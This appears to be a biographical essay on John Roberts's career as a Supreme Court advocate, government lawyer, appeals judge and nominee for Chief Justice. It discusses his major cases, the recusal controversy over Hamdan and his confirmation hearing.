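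An advocate rarely gets through a prepared speech, because the justices interrupt within a minute or two. Roberts was skilled at answering the question and then using the answer to return to his theme. Lawyers who faced him describe a calm, conversational manner, though he often felt ill beforehand. "Impassioned rhetoric doesn't work with the Supreme Court," he once told a journalist. In a 1997 article, he suggested a crafty tactic for respondents, who cannot reply if the petitioner saves a few minutes for rebuttal. Near the end of their argument, they should make an indirect challenge that the petitioner would feel bound to answer instead of giving the rebuttal he had prepared.

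The method had limits. In a case that Roberts lost 5–4, he told Justice Anthony Kennedy that a question was "beside the point". According to a textbook on advocacy that Grunwald cites, Roberts was right but could have been more tactful. After losing 9–0 for the computer company Digital, he joked that the vote was 9–0 only because there were nine justices.

### *United States v. Halper*

Roberts first argued before the Supreme Court in January 1989, in the case of Irwin Halper, who managed a medical laboratory in New York. Halper had submitted 65 false claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. He claimed $12 on each when the laboratory was entitled to $3, defrauding the government of $585 in total. A criminal court sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $5,000. The government then sued him under a civil law that set a penalty of $2,000 for each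 false claim, or $130,000 in total, more than 220 times what he had taken.

The Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause forbids the government to punish a person twice for the same offence. The government argued that a civil penalty is compensation, not punishment. The trial judge thought $130,000 had no sensible relation to the government's loss, even counting the cost of the investigation, and refused to award it. When the government appealed, Halper had no lawyer in the Supreme Court. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, asked Roberts, his former clerk, to take the case unpaid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberts Donated Help to Gay Rights Case*.

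Roberts won unanimously. The Court held that after a criminal conviction the government may recover a rough estimate of its losses, but may not collect a civil penalty so far above them that only punishment or deterrence can explain it. The justices sent the case back to let the government try to prove that its losses were larger than the judge had thought.

Eight years later the Court abandoned this test in *Hudson v. United States*, a case about bankers who had paid civil penalties and then faced criminal charges. The justices asked mainly whether Congress had meant the penalty to be civil, and required very clear proof before treating such a penalty as criminal. Under *Halper*, a judge could not compare the penalty with the loss until the second case was over, although the clause is supposed to prevent a second prosecution from starting. Only five justices joined the opinion that discarded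 the *Halper* test, although press accounts describe a 9–0 reversal. All nine did agree that the prosecution could go ahead.

Grunwald suggests that the justices had decided Roberts "lured them further than they wanted to go". That may overstate his influence. In *Halper*, the Court described its rule as one for rare cases, and in 1997 it objected partly to the many novel claims that other defendants had since based on that rule.

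### Deputy to the Solicitor General

In October 1989 Roberts became Principal Deputy to Kenneth Starr, his old colleague from Smith's staff and now Solicitor General. Besides its Supreme Court work, the office approves every appeal the federal government makes. Most of its lawyers are career civil servants, but Roberts held a political post. Charles Cooper, a friend who had served in the Reagan administration, told the Los Angeles Times that Roberts got the job because he was "simpatico with the administration" (*With Starr, Roberts Pushed Reagan Agenda*).

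*Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990) caused the most conflict within the government. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, gave minority-owned applicants extra credit when companies competed for the same licence. Metro Broadcasting lost a contest for a television station in Orlando, Florida, to a company that was 90 percent Hispanic-owned, and it challenged the policy as racial discrimination. Congress had ordered the commission to keep the policy, and a Solicitor General normally defends an agency in that position. But Starr had withdrawn, and Roberts, acting in his place, argued in a brief that the policy was unconstitutional, so the commission's own lawyers had to defend it.

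They won by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress could use racial preferences to serve an important goal, here a wider range of voices on the air, even if the preferences did not make up for past discrimination. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), which concerned a highway contract, the Court overruled that part of the decision and held federal racial preferences to the strictest constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and means closely fitted to it. Roberts's side had prevailed, largely because four of the five justices in the *Metro* majority had retired by 1995, while all four dissenters were still on the Court.

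In 1990 some government lawyers wondered whether Roberts was politicising the office. Critics could argue that a Solicitor General should defend a federal policy whenever there is a respectable argument for it, and there plainly was one here, since five justices accepted it. Thomas Merrill, another deputy, replied that the programme violated the Constitution and that the office should tell the Court so. Roberts's defenders can add that four justices agreed with him and that the commission still got its hearing. These points show that his position was reasonable, but they don't explain why he had to take it when he could have defended the policy or filed nothing.

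The brief in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) drew more public attention. Federal regulations barred clinics from discussing abortion with patients in federally funded family planning programmes. Doctors and clinics argued that this violated free speech and the right to abortion that the Court had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Starr, Roberts and their colleagues defended the regulations and added, "We continue to believe that Roe was wrongly decided and should be overruled." The Court upheld the regulations 5–4 without reconsidering *Roe*.

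Merrill said that President George H. W. Bush had campaigned for overruling *Roe* and that the office only had to decide how to go about it. The word "continue" supports his account, because the government had already asked the Court to overrule *Roe* before Roberts arrived. But the government did not need the sentence to win. The sentence shows that Roberts was willing to sign a strong statement of the administration's position, but it does not establish his own view. In 2005 he told senators that *Roe* was "settled as a precedent of the Court".

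He also argued for the government in a case about blockades of abortion clinics. Women in Virginia had sued the protesters under an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan, which applied to conspiracies to deprive a class of people of equal rights. Roberts said he was not defending the protesters' conduct. He argued that they objected to abortion no matter who sought it, and so did not "deny to someone what they would permit to others" (KANW, 2005). The Court agreed, 6–3. Deborah Ellis, who represented the women, thought the government should have stayed out of the case.

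Some of the 81 Supreme Court briefs Roberts signed in those years are evidence to the contrary. In one case, two Louisiana guards had beaten a shackled prisoner, and an appeals court threw out his $800 award because his injuries were not serious enough. Roberts noticed the case and took the prisoner's side. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that guards who beat a prisoner maliciously can violate the Constitution even without causing serious injury.

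His colleagues disagreed about how political he was. Susan Carle, then in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, told the Los Angeles Times that he saw it as his mission to bring conservative views to civil rights law. Maureen Mahoney, who worked with him in the Solicitor General's office, remembered a "scholastic atmosphere" and no agenda. Merrill recalled that Roberts listened, smiled and kept his philosophy to himself, which may explain their different impressions.

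### Private clients

After Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 and Roberts's first judicial nomination lapsed, Roberts went back to Hogan & Hartson. The Supreme Court was taking fewer cases by then, and even leading advocates had to compete for clients.

Roberts represented the state of Alaska in *Alaska v. Native Village of Venetie* (1998). A tribal government wanted to tax a contractor that was building a school on the tribe's land, which it could do only if its 1.8 million acres counted as "Indian country", land under the special protection of the federal government. Roberts prepared by flying over the Arctic Circle and visiting native villages. He argued that Congress had ended that status in 1971, when it abolished most of Alaska's reservations and transferred the land to companies owned by Alaska Natives. The Court ruled unanimously for the state.

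Roberts toured a car factory to prepare for *Toyota v. Williams* (2002), in which he represented Toyota. Ella Williams had developed painful conditions in her arms and hands on an assembly line, and said that Toyota had failed to accommodate her disability. A lower court had found her disabled because she could not do certain manual tasks at work. Roberts persuaded all nine justices that the court should instead have asked whether she could do the things most people do every day, such as washing and household chores. Congress rejected this strict reading when it amended the disability law in 2008.

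Both of those clients resisted claims by less powerful people. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), though, Roberts represented a public agency that had stopped landowners from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up a plan to protect the water. The owners argued that even a temporary ban on all building was a taking of their property, for which the agency had to pay. Roberts answered that land keeps some value if its owner can build on it later, so courts should weigh the circumstances of each ban. He won 6–3, with Rehnquist in dissent. Roberts represented the agency even though his writing on the Takings Clause as a law student might have suggested that he would favour landowners.

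Roberts also gave unpaid, behind-the-scenes help to the challengers in *Romer v. Evans*. The case concerned a measure Colorado voters approved in 1992 that barred the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. Jean Dubofsky, who led the challenge, came to Washington to prepare, and several lawyers sent her to Roberts. Walter Smith, who ran his firm's unpaid work, asked him to help and recalled that he agreed at once. Roberts told Dubofsky to count the votes she needed and to master exactly how the state court had ruled. He then played a justice like Scalia at a practice argument. When Scalia demanded citations from the state court's ruling during the Supreme Court argument, she had them ready. The Court ruled for her side 6–3 in 1996.

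Dubofsky called parts of Roberts's advice "absolutely crucial". After the story alarmed some conservatives in 2005, The Washington Times (2005) reassured them that he had spent only about five hours on the case, at a practice argument. Dubofsky also remembered meeting him to discuss strategy, so five hours may be too low, but even a few hours with someone who knew the Court so well could have helped a great deal. Roberts did not mention the case in his answers to the Senate. Smith thought he had probably forgotten it, since he had neither written the briefs nor argued the case.

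Roberts took a larger part in another unpaid case, representing about 1,000 poor residents of Washington who had lost welfare benefits in a budget crisis. He argued that the city should have given them formal notice first. An appeals court ruled against him in 1995, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### The Florida recount

In November 2000, when the presidential election depended on a disputed count in Florida, Roberts went to Tallahassee to help George W. Bush, though he signed no briefs. *Roberts v. Florida Voters* (Facing South, 2005) quotes a Los Angeles Times report that he advised Governor Jeb Bush, the candidate's brother, on what the governor and legislature might do if the courts favoured Al Gore.

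Roberts served as "legal consultant, lawsuit editor and prep coach" during the 2000 Florida recount, according to the Miami Herald, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Roberts and the recount*. Ted Cruz, who recruited him, said he stayed for a week to ten days. In the Herald's article, reproduced on Common Dreams, Jeb Bush recalled only a 30-minute meeting, for which Roberts had paid his own fare. Theodore Olson, who argued the case for George W. Bush in the Supreme Court, said in the same article that he was certain Roberts had taken part in a practice argument but could not remember which briefs, if any, he had reviewed. Roberts was one of hundreds of Republican lawyers involved, and two others, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, later joined him on the Court, as CNN's *Supreme Court is about to have 3 Bush v. Gore alumni sitting* (2020) noted.

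### What the clients reveal

Roberts's private cases support lawyers' claim that they do not necessarily share their clients' views. He had attacked a racial preference in 1990, but in *Rice v. Cayetano* in 1999 he defended Hawaii's rule that only descendants of the islands' original inhabitants could vote for the trustees of a state agency serving them. The justices asked him 52 sceptical questions in half an hour and ruled 7–2 that the rule was racial discrimination. He had also persuaded the Court in 1990 to dismiss an environmental group's suit over public land, but in 2002 he defended limits on building at Lake Tahoe.

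Private practice also limited Roberts's choice of cases. Tom Goldstein, a younger advocate who telephoned lawyers with promising cases to offer his services, described Roberts's view as "you let cases come to you". If Roberts worked that way, his client list mostly shows who wanted to hire him. The civil rights researcher Daniel Losen told Education Week (2005) that Roberts's cases were "not favorable on civil rights by any measure". That is fair for many of them, but companies, universities and states could afford a Supreme Court specialist, and the people suing them often could not.

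Unpaid work should reveal more about a lawyer's views than paid work, since it is easier to refuse, but Hogan & Hartson expected its partners to volunteer, and Smith brought *Romer* to Roberts. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights group, had good reason to welcome the news, but its statement, *Roberts' Role in Gay Case Re-emphasizes Need for Full Examination*, concluded that his help "adds little to our understanding" of how he would vote. His work on the case does suggest that he had no strong objection to helping that side win. His work on the recount only confirms which party he was already known to support.

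His government work is better evidence of his own views. He had sought a political post in an administration he agreed with, and Cooper thought it fair to infer that he accepted the substance of its arguments, though not every line. *Metro Broadcasting* is the strongest example because Starr was out of the case, which left Roberts in charge, and he took a position that his office's usual practice did not require. That position also matches what he had written about quotas as a young adviser to Smith.

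### His record and his study of the bar

Newspapers in 2005 credited Roberts with 39 Supreme Court arguments and 25 wins. Benac and Grunwald both give these figures, and a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2005) repeats the number of arguments. All three may rely on the same list. Roberts argued *Halper* in his first period at the firm and 18 cases as a partner. That leaves 20 for the government, consistent with Benac's "roughly half" each for government and private practice. The published tallies do not divide the wins in the same way.

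Roberts won 25 of the 39 cases he argued before the Court, or 64 percent. That record is good but less remarkable than it sounds, because the Court rules for the petitioner in roughly two cases out of three. His reputation rested more on the opinion of people who heard him argue. Ted Cruz, who clerked for Chief Justice William Rehnquist in the 1990s, recalled Rehnquist saying that most of the other justices would name Roberts as the best lawyer who appeared before them.

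After a year as a judge, Roberts gave a lecture on his old profession, published as *Oral Advocacy and the Re-emergence of a Supreme Court Bar* (2005). He compared the lawyers who argued in the Court's 1980 term with those who argued in the 2002 term, leaving out the Solicitor General's office because its lawyers appear so frequently.

| Lawyers from outside the Solicitor General's office | 1980 term | 2002 term |
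|---|---|---|
| Had argued there before | Under 20% | Over 44% |
| Had argued there at least three times before | 10% | 33% |
| Share of arguments by lawyers who appeared more than once that term | 2.5% | 24% |

Roberts thought the trend toward specialist advocates reinforced itself, since a client whose opponent hires a specialist will want one too. He expected specialists to improve the arguments but thought something was lost when a case from Iowa no longer had an Iowa lawyer. He was also uneasy that the Solicitor General's office now took part in more than 80 percent of argued cases. He would find it "very troubling" if the executive branch gave its views in every case, like "a sort of super law clerk".

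Specialists have remained dominant. According to SCOTUSblog (2021), "expert" advocates made 106 of the 148 appearances in the 2020 term, or 72 percent. That count includes government lawyers and anyone from an office whose members have more than ten arguments between them, so it is not comparable to Roberts's 44 percent. Lazarus, Roberts's friend and former roommate, went further than Roberts, arguing in *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court* that the new bar had changed both which cases the Court takes and how it decides them.

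Roberts also tested whether the number of questions the justices ask each side predicts the result. He took the first and last cases from each of the seven argument sessions in the 1980 and 2003 terms, 28 cases in all, and counted the questions to each side. The side that got more questions lost 24 times, or 86 percent, compared with about 14 expected by chance. He joked that the secret of advocacy was to get the Court to ask your opponent more questions. The joke reverses cause and effect, because justices probably ask more questions of a side they already doubt. In *The New Oral Argument*, Jacobi and Sag (2019) examined 55 years of arguments and also found that justices tend to direct more questions and comments at the side they will vote against.

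The psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman studied 25 cases that the Court decided 5–4 after Roberts became Chief Justice. In 23 of them, Roberts asked more questions of the side he voted against, averaging 14.3 for that side and 3.6 for the other, as the ABA Journal's *A Roberts Grilling Is Bad Sign* reported. Wrightsman took this as a sign that Roberts was predisposed against some arguments before he heard them. In his lecture, Roberts had described himself as "aggressively skeptical" of both sides until the argument, when he began to make up his mind. The difference in his questioning is hard to reconcile with that description, at least in the closest cases.

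## From nominee to Chief Justice, 1992 to 2005

### Three attempts at one court

President George H. W. Bush nominated Roberts to the D.C. Circuit on 27 January 1992, Roberts's thirty-seventh birthday. A nomination goes first to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which normally holds a hearing and then votes on whether to send it to the full Senate, where a majority vote confirms the judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations* (2004), a nomination can fail at any of these stages without anyone voting against it. The committee may never hold a hearing, or may hold one and never vote, and the full Senate may not vote on a nominee the committee has approved. If the Senate adjourns or takes a long recess before acting, the nomination normally goes back to the President, who must submit it again.

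Democrats controlled the Senate in 1992 and never gave Roberts a hearing, according to Fox News' *Roberts Rocky Road to Federal Bench*. George W. Bush nominated him to the same court on 9 May 2001, but within weeks a Republican senator left the party, which gave Democrats control of the Senate again. Bush renominated Roberts on 4 September, after the summer recess, but the Senate again did not vote, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Republicans won back the Senate in November 2002, and Bush nominated him once more in January 2003.

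Even then the committee argued over procedure. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the Republican majority sent Roberts's nomination to the full Senate over the objections of every Democrat on the committee. A committee rule required at least one member of the minority to agree before the majority could force a vote. To settle the dispute, Roberts returned for a second hearing and the Democrats promised him a vote. The committee approved him 16–3, and on 8 May 2003 the Senate confirmed him by voice vote, which left no record of how each senator voted.

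Roberts's qualifications had not been the obstacle. Under President Clinton, a Republican Senate had let the D.C. Circuit nominations of Allen Snyder and Elena Kagan lapse. Snyder was a partner in a large firm and, like Roberts, a former Rehnquist clerk. Kagan later joined Roberts on the Supreme Court.

### Two years as an appeals judge

On each panel, Roberts either wrote the opinion, joined a colleague's, concurred separately or dissented. Many of the D.C. Circuit's cases concern whether a federal agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons for its decision. In 2004, his only full calendar year on the court, Roberts wrote opinions in cases involving the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Labor Relations Board, the National Transportation Safety Board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

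Roberts took part in hundreds of cases and wrote about 49 opinions. PBS (2007) observed that such a short record gave his opponents little to use against him. Two of the opinions, one about a French fry and the other about a toad, still became famous in 2005.

On 23 October 2000, 12-year-old Ansche Hedgepeth ate a French fry in a Washington Metro station, where eating was illegal. A plainclothes officer arrested her. Police searched and handcuffed her, took her shoelaces, fingerprinted her and held her for about three hours until her mother came. An adult would usually have received a citation, but the policy did not allow officers to give one to a child. In October 2004, a court ruled that the policy did not violate the Constitution (FindLaw, *Hedgepeth v. Washington Metro. Area Transit Auth*, 2004).

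Roberts's opinion, which the Los Angeles Times' *Eating a Single French Fry in a Metrorail Station* (2005) excerpted at length, dealt separately with the arrest and the difference in treatment. The arrest was the easier issue. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, but the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that police with probable cause may arrest someone for even a trivial offence, and nobody disputed that Hedgepeth had eaten the fry.

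Her other argument was that the policy denied children equal protection. Courts demand a very strong reason for laws that classify people by race, but they uphold most other classifications that are rationally linked to a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court had already applied this more lenient test to classifications based on old age, and Hedgepeth's lawyers wanted a stricter test for those based on youth. Roberts replied that youth is relevant to government more often than old age is, and that children grow out of it, while "the old can but grow more so". He then found a rational link, because a child who is handed a citation can give a false name and the parents may never hear of the offence, whereas detention ensures that a parent must come.

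He doubted that this was worth "the youthful trauma and tears", but thought judges should not decide that question. His defenders could fairly cite the case as an example of restraint, since he plainly disliked the policy he upheld. But restraint was easy here, because precedent determined most of the answer and the transit authority had already dropped the policy after bad publicity.

### The toad and the Commerce Clause

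Roberts had more freedom in *Rancho Viejo v. Norton*. A developer wanted to build on 202 acres in San Diego County, and the government found that the plan would probably endanger the arroyo toad, a protected species. Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act under its power to regulate commerce "among the several States", and the developer sued, arguing that protecting this toad was beyond that power. Garland (2003), writing for a panel without Roberts, followed an earlier D.C. Circuit decision and ruled for the government. The developer then asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The court refused in July 2003, less than three months after Roberts's confirmation, and Roberts and Judge David Sentelle dissented.

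The Supreme Court had twice limited Congress's commerce power. It struck down a ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) and part of a law on violence against women in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), because neither law regulated economic activity. Dissenting in the D.C. Circuit's *Rancho Viejo, LLC v. Gale A. Norton* (2003), Roberts argued that the panel should have asked whether harming toads, which the law at issue forbids, affects interstate commerce. The panel had instead relied on the fact that the company was building houses for sale.

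He argued that the panel's approach was inconsistent with *Lopez*. The Supreme Court had struck down the gun law on its face, which it may do only if there is no situation in which the law would be valid. Under the panel's approach, the law would have been valid if a member of an interstate gun ring had brought a gun to a school to sell it, because a court could have counted the commercial purpose behind the forbidden act. The challenge in *Lopez* would therefore have failed. The Fifth Circuit had recently made the same argument, and Roberts thought that the conflict between the two appeals courts justified a rehearing.

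Roberts's argument is clever, but it depends on how one describes the regulated activity. He is right if the company was "taking toads", but if it was grading land for a housing estate, the activity looks commercial and unlike anything in *Lopez*.

Hilden (2005) called Roberts an "extreme proponent" of states' rights in the subtitle of *Supreme Court Nominee John Roberts's Controversial Environmental Law Dissent*. His opinion does not go that far. Sentelle wrote that protecting a purely local toad fell outside every category of the commerce power. Roberts said only that the panel's reasoning seemed inconsistent with precedent, and that a rehearing would let the court consider other grounds for upholding the law. The Fifth Circuit had found such a ground. Still, Roberts did not have to write an opinion, and his best-known phrase, about a "hapless toad" that never leaves California "for reasons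 of its own", doesn't suggest much sympathy for the government's case.

### *Hamdan* and the job interviews

Salim Ahmed Hamdan had been Osama bin Laden's driver in Afghanistan. The government held him at Guantanamo Bay and planned to try him before a military commission, a panel of officers whose rules gave defendants fewer protections than an ordinary court-martial. A district judge stopped the trial. On 15 July 2005 a panel of three appeals judges, including Roberts, reversed that decision. Roberts joined Judge Raymond Randolph's opinion without writing separately.

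Randolph's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Salim Ahmed Hamdan v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2005) held that Congress had authorised the military commissions in its resolution after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in two older statutes. It also held that prisoners could not enforce the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war in an American court, and that the Convention would not have helped Hamdan even if they could. Most of the Convention covers only wars between states that have signed it, and al Qaeda is not a state. Common Article 3 guarantees humane treatment and a fair trial in a conflict "not of an international character", but President Bush had decided that the war with al Qaeda was international in scope, and the court deferred to him.

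The third judge, Stephen Williams, agreed with the result but not with this last step. He read "international" literally, as "between nations". On that reading, a war between a nation and a terrorist group is not international, so Common Article 3 applies.

Four days later Bush announced Roberts's nomination to the Supreme Court. In August Roberts told the Senate in a questionnaire that administration officials had been interviewing him while the case was before him, which Hamdan's lawyers had not known. Roberts met Attorney General Alberto Gonzales on 1 April, six days before the argument. He met Gonzales again on 3 May, with Vice President Dick Cheney and four other senior officials, and met the White House counsel, Harriet Miers, on 23 May.

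Three professors of legal ethics, Stephen Gillers, David Luban and Steven Lubet, argued in Slate that this broke the federal law on disqualification. A judge must withdraw if his "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", even if he is in fact impartial. They cited a Washington judge who had discussed a job with the Justice Department while its lawyers were prosecuting a man in his court. An appeals court threw out the conviction, though nobody had shown bias. The professors accepted that Roberts had voted as he thought the law required and did not question his fitness for the Supreme Court. They thought he should have withdrawn, or that he or Gonzales should have told the other side. (Luban disclosed that he taught at the same law school as Hamdan's principal lawyer.)

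In *Conflict charge against Roberts unfounded*, Ronald Rotunda answered that the duty to withdraw in the Washington case began when the judge decided to accept the job. Roberts had no offer before 15 July, and no seat was vacant when the interviews began. Rotunda also warned that a stricter rule would let a president remove any judge from a case by asking whether the judge wanted a promotion.

Rotunda's practical point is good, but the precedent supports him less than he claimed. According to the passage he quoted, the judge in that case had a duty to withdraw by the time he accepted, which leaves open whether he had one earlier. Rotunda also did not address the professors' milder suggestion. Telling Hamdan's lawyers about the interviews would have put little burden on the government and would not have removed anyone from the case.

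The Washington Examiner's *A Question of Ethics* called the charge "dubious" and pointed out that the panel was unanimous. The judges agreed on who won, but they split two to one on Common Article 3, so Roberts's vote decided that issue, which mattered to every other prisoner taken in the same war. Several senators raised the subject at the confirmation hearing, but Roberts did not comment because the case was still pending, according to Rotunda's *The Propriety of a Judge's Failure to Recuse* (2006).

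On 29 June 2006 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to three in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. Roberts took no part because he was one of the judges whose decision was under review. The Court held that the commission's rules violated both American military law and Common Article 3, which it read much as Williams had. The ruling did not address the ethics dispute, but it gave the three professors the remedy they had said they would prefer.

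### From O'Connor's seat to Rehnquist's

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor announced her retirement on 1 July 2005, and on 19 July Bush chose Roberts to succeed her. The American Bar Association's committee on judges unanimously gave him its highest rating. Democrats pressed for his files from the Solicitor General's office, but the administration refused, arguing that government lawyers would stop writing frankly if senators might later read their memos. Past Solicitors General of both parties had made the same argument. The refusal left senators with thousands of pages from Roberts's twenties but almost nothing from the job in which he had asked the Court to overrule *Roe v. Wade* and to strike down a federal racial preference.

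Rehnquist died on 3 September, three days before the hearing was due to begin. Bush announced on 5 September that he would nominate Roberts for Chief Justice instead, and the next day he withdrew the first nomination and sent the Senate the new one. The hearing began on 12 September and lasted four days.

### Balls and strikes

After listening to 21 speeches, Roberts told the senators that judges are like umpires, who "don't make the rules, they apply them". He promised to remember that his job was "to call balls and strikes, and not to pitch or bat". In baseball, the umpire decides whether each pitch crossed a fixed zone over the plate. Roberts said he had no agenda or platform. He also recalled that when he argued cases against the United States, he only had to persuade the justices that he was right on the law, and the most powerful government in the world would give way.

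Roberts's comparison of judges to umpires describes *Hedgepeth* quite well, because the Supreme Court had already set the legal standard he had to apply. It fits the Supreme Court less well, because that court chooses most of its cases and can overrule its own precedents. Senator Barack Obama, who voted against Roberts, told the Senate that precedent and the ordinary rules of interpretation settle about 95 percent of cases, and that a justice's own values matter in the rest.

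Roberts's testimony the next morning supports Obama's point. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a supporter of abortion rights, spent his first half-hour on *Roe*. According to the committee's transcript, Roberts called overruling a precedent "a jolt to the legal system", though sometimes justified, as when the Court ended school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. He said that thinking the earlier decision wrong is not enough, and that the justices also consider how far people have come to rely on it, whether it has proved workable and whether later cases have undermined it. Applying these factors takes judgment, and two honest justices can weigh them differently.

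Roberts said that *Roe* was settled as a precedent and that a judge should begin with *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 decision that reaffirmed its central holding. He agreed that the Constitution protects privacy. Specter read him a December 1981 memo that called privacy a "so-called" right, and Roberts answered that he had been passing on another lawyer's speech to an Attorney General who shared that lawyer's doubts. He would not say whether later cases had eroded *Roe*, or whether it had become part of the national culture, as Rehnquist had once said of the warnings police give suspects. When Specter produced a chart of 38 cases in which the Court could have overruled *Roe* and asked whether they made it a "super-duper precedent", Roberts again referred to *Casey*.

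He refused because abortion cases were before the Court and earlier nominees had done the same. But his answers committed him to very little, since a justice could respect *Roe* as a precedent, apply all his factors and still vote to overrule it. When five justices overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), Roberts did not join them and called their decision "a serious jolt to the legal system". He did vote to uphold Mississippi's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks, which meant discarding the rule, central to both *Roe* and *Casey*, that a state may not ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb.

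### The arguments and the votes

Roberts's supporters pointed mainly to his ability. Senator John Warner, a former partner in Roberts's law firm, said that in more than a quarter of a century he had seen no nominee with stronger qualifications. Former colleagues and opponents praised Roberts's fairness, and his supporters took *Hedgepeth* and the umpire comparison as signs that he knew the limits of a judge's job.

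His opponents relied on the government papers. In its preliminary review, People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, found that his record fell "far short" of showing a commitment to civil and constitutional rights. Representative John Lewis, whom Alabama police had beaten on a voting rights march in 1965, testified against him. Roberts replied that he had been a staff lawyer stating his superiors' policy, so senators had to guess how much of it he still believed.

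In August the abortion rights group NARAL broadcast an advertisement accusing Roberts of filing briefs in support of a clinic bomber, but it backfired. His brief dealt with blockades, and he had filed it almost seven years before the bombing. Even some supporters of abortion rights objected, and NARAL withdrew the advertisement.

On 22 September the committee backed Roberts 13–5, with three of its eight Democrats in favour. Reynolds (2005) reported in *Supreme Court Nominee Roberts Wins Senate Panel's Backing* that Democrats disagreed about tactics as well as about Roberts. Some thought that supporting such a qualified candidate would give them more influence over Bush's next choice, and others feared that it would encourage him to pick someone more conservative. The next choice mattered more to the balance of the Court because Roberts would replace another conservative, while the next nominee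 would replace O'Connor, who had often cast the deciding vote.

A week later the Senate confirmed him 78–22. All 55 Republicans and one independent voted yes, and the Democrats split 22–22. He took the constitutional oath the same day.

### The umpire in 2026

Critics of the Court now almost always mention Roberts's comparison of judges to umpires when they discuss him. They can contrast that promise of neutrality with *Callais* and the Federal Trade Commission ruling, in which the six justices appointed by Republican presidents outvoted the three appointed by Democrats.

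Roberts rejects the inference. In 2018, after President Trump complained of an "Obama judge", he answered that the country has no Obama judges or Trump judges, and he has recently insisted again that the justices are not political actors. He can point to his 2012 vote, which saved President Obama's health insurance law, and to the decision he wrote in February 2026 against Trump's emergency tariffs. These cases are good evidence that he does not simply vote for his party. They are weaker evidence that he judges like an umpire, because a judge can be independent of his party and still have firm views about what the rules ought to be.

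### What the office adds

The Chief Justice has one vote of nine. He presides when the justices meet to discuss cases, and if he is in the majority, he decides who will write the opinion. Otherwise, the longest-serving justice in the majority decides. The choice matters because the author can justify the same result on narrow or broad grounds, and lower courts must follow the reasoning. Roberts assigned the Federal Trade Commission case to himself and *Callais* to Alito.

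As Chief Justice, he also heads the federal judiciary. He presides over the Judicial Conference, the body of senior judges that sets policy for the federal courts, and chairs the board of the Federal Judicial Center. He appoints the judges of the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents.

Roberts publishes a report on the federal courts every 31 December, usually on a single theme. In the 2023 report, on artificial intelligence, he warned about lawyers who had cited cases that a chatbot invented. He also predicted that AI would change judges' work, especially in the trial courts, but would not replace judges.
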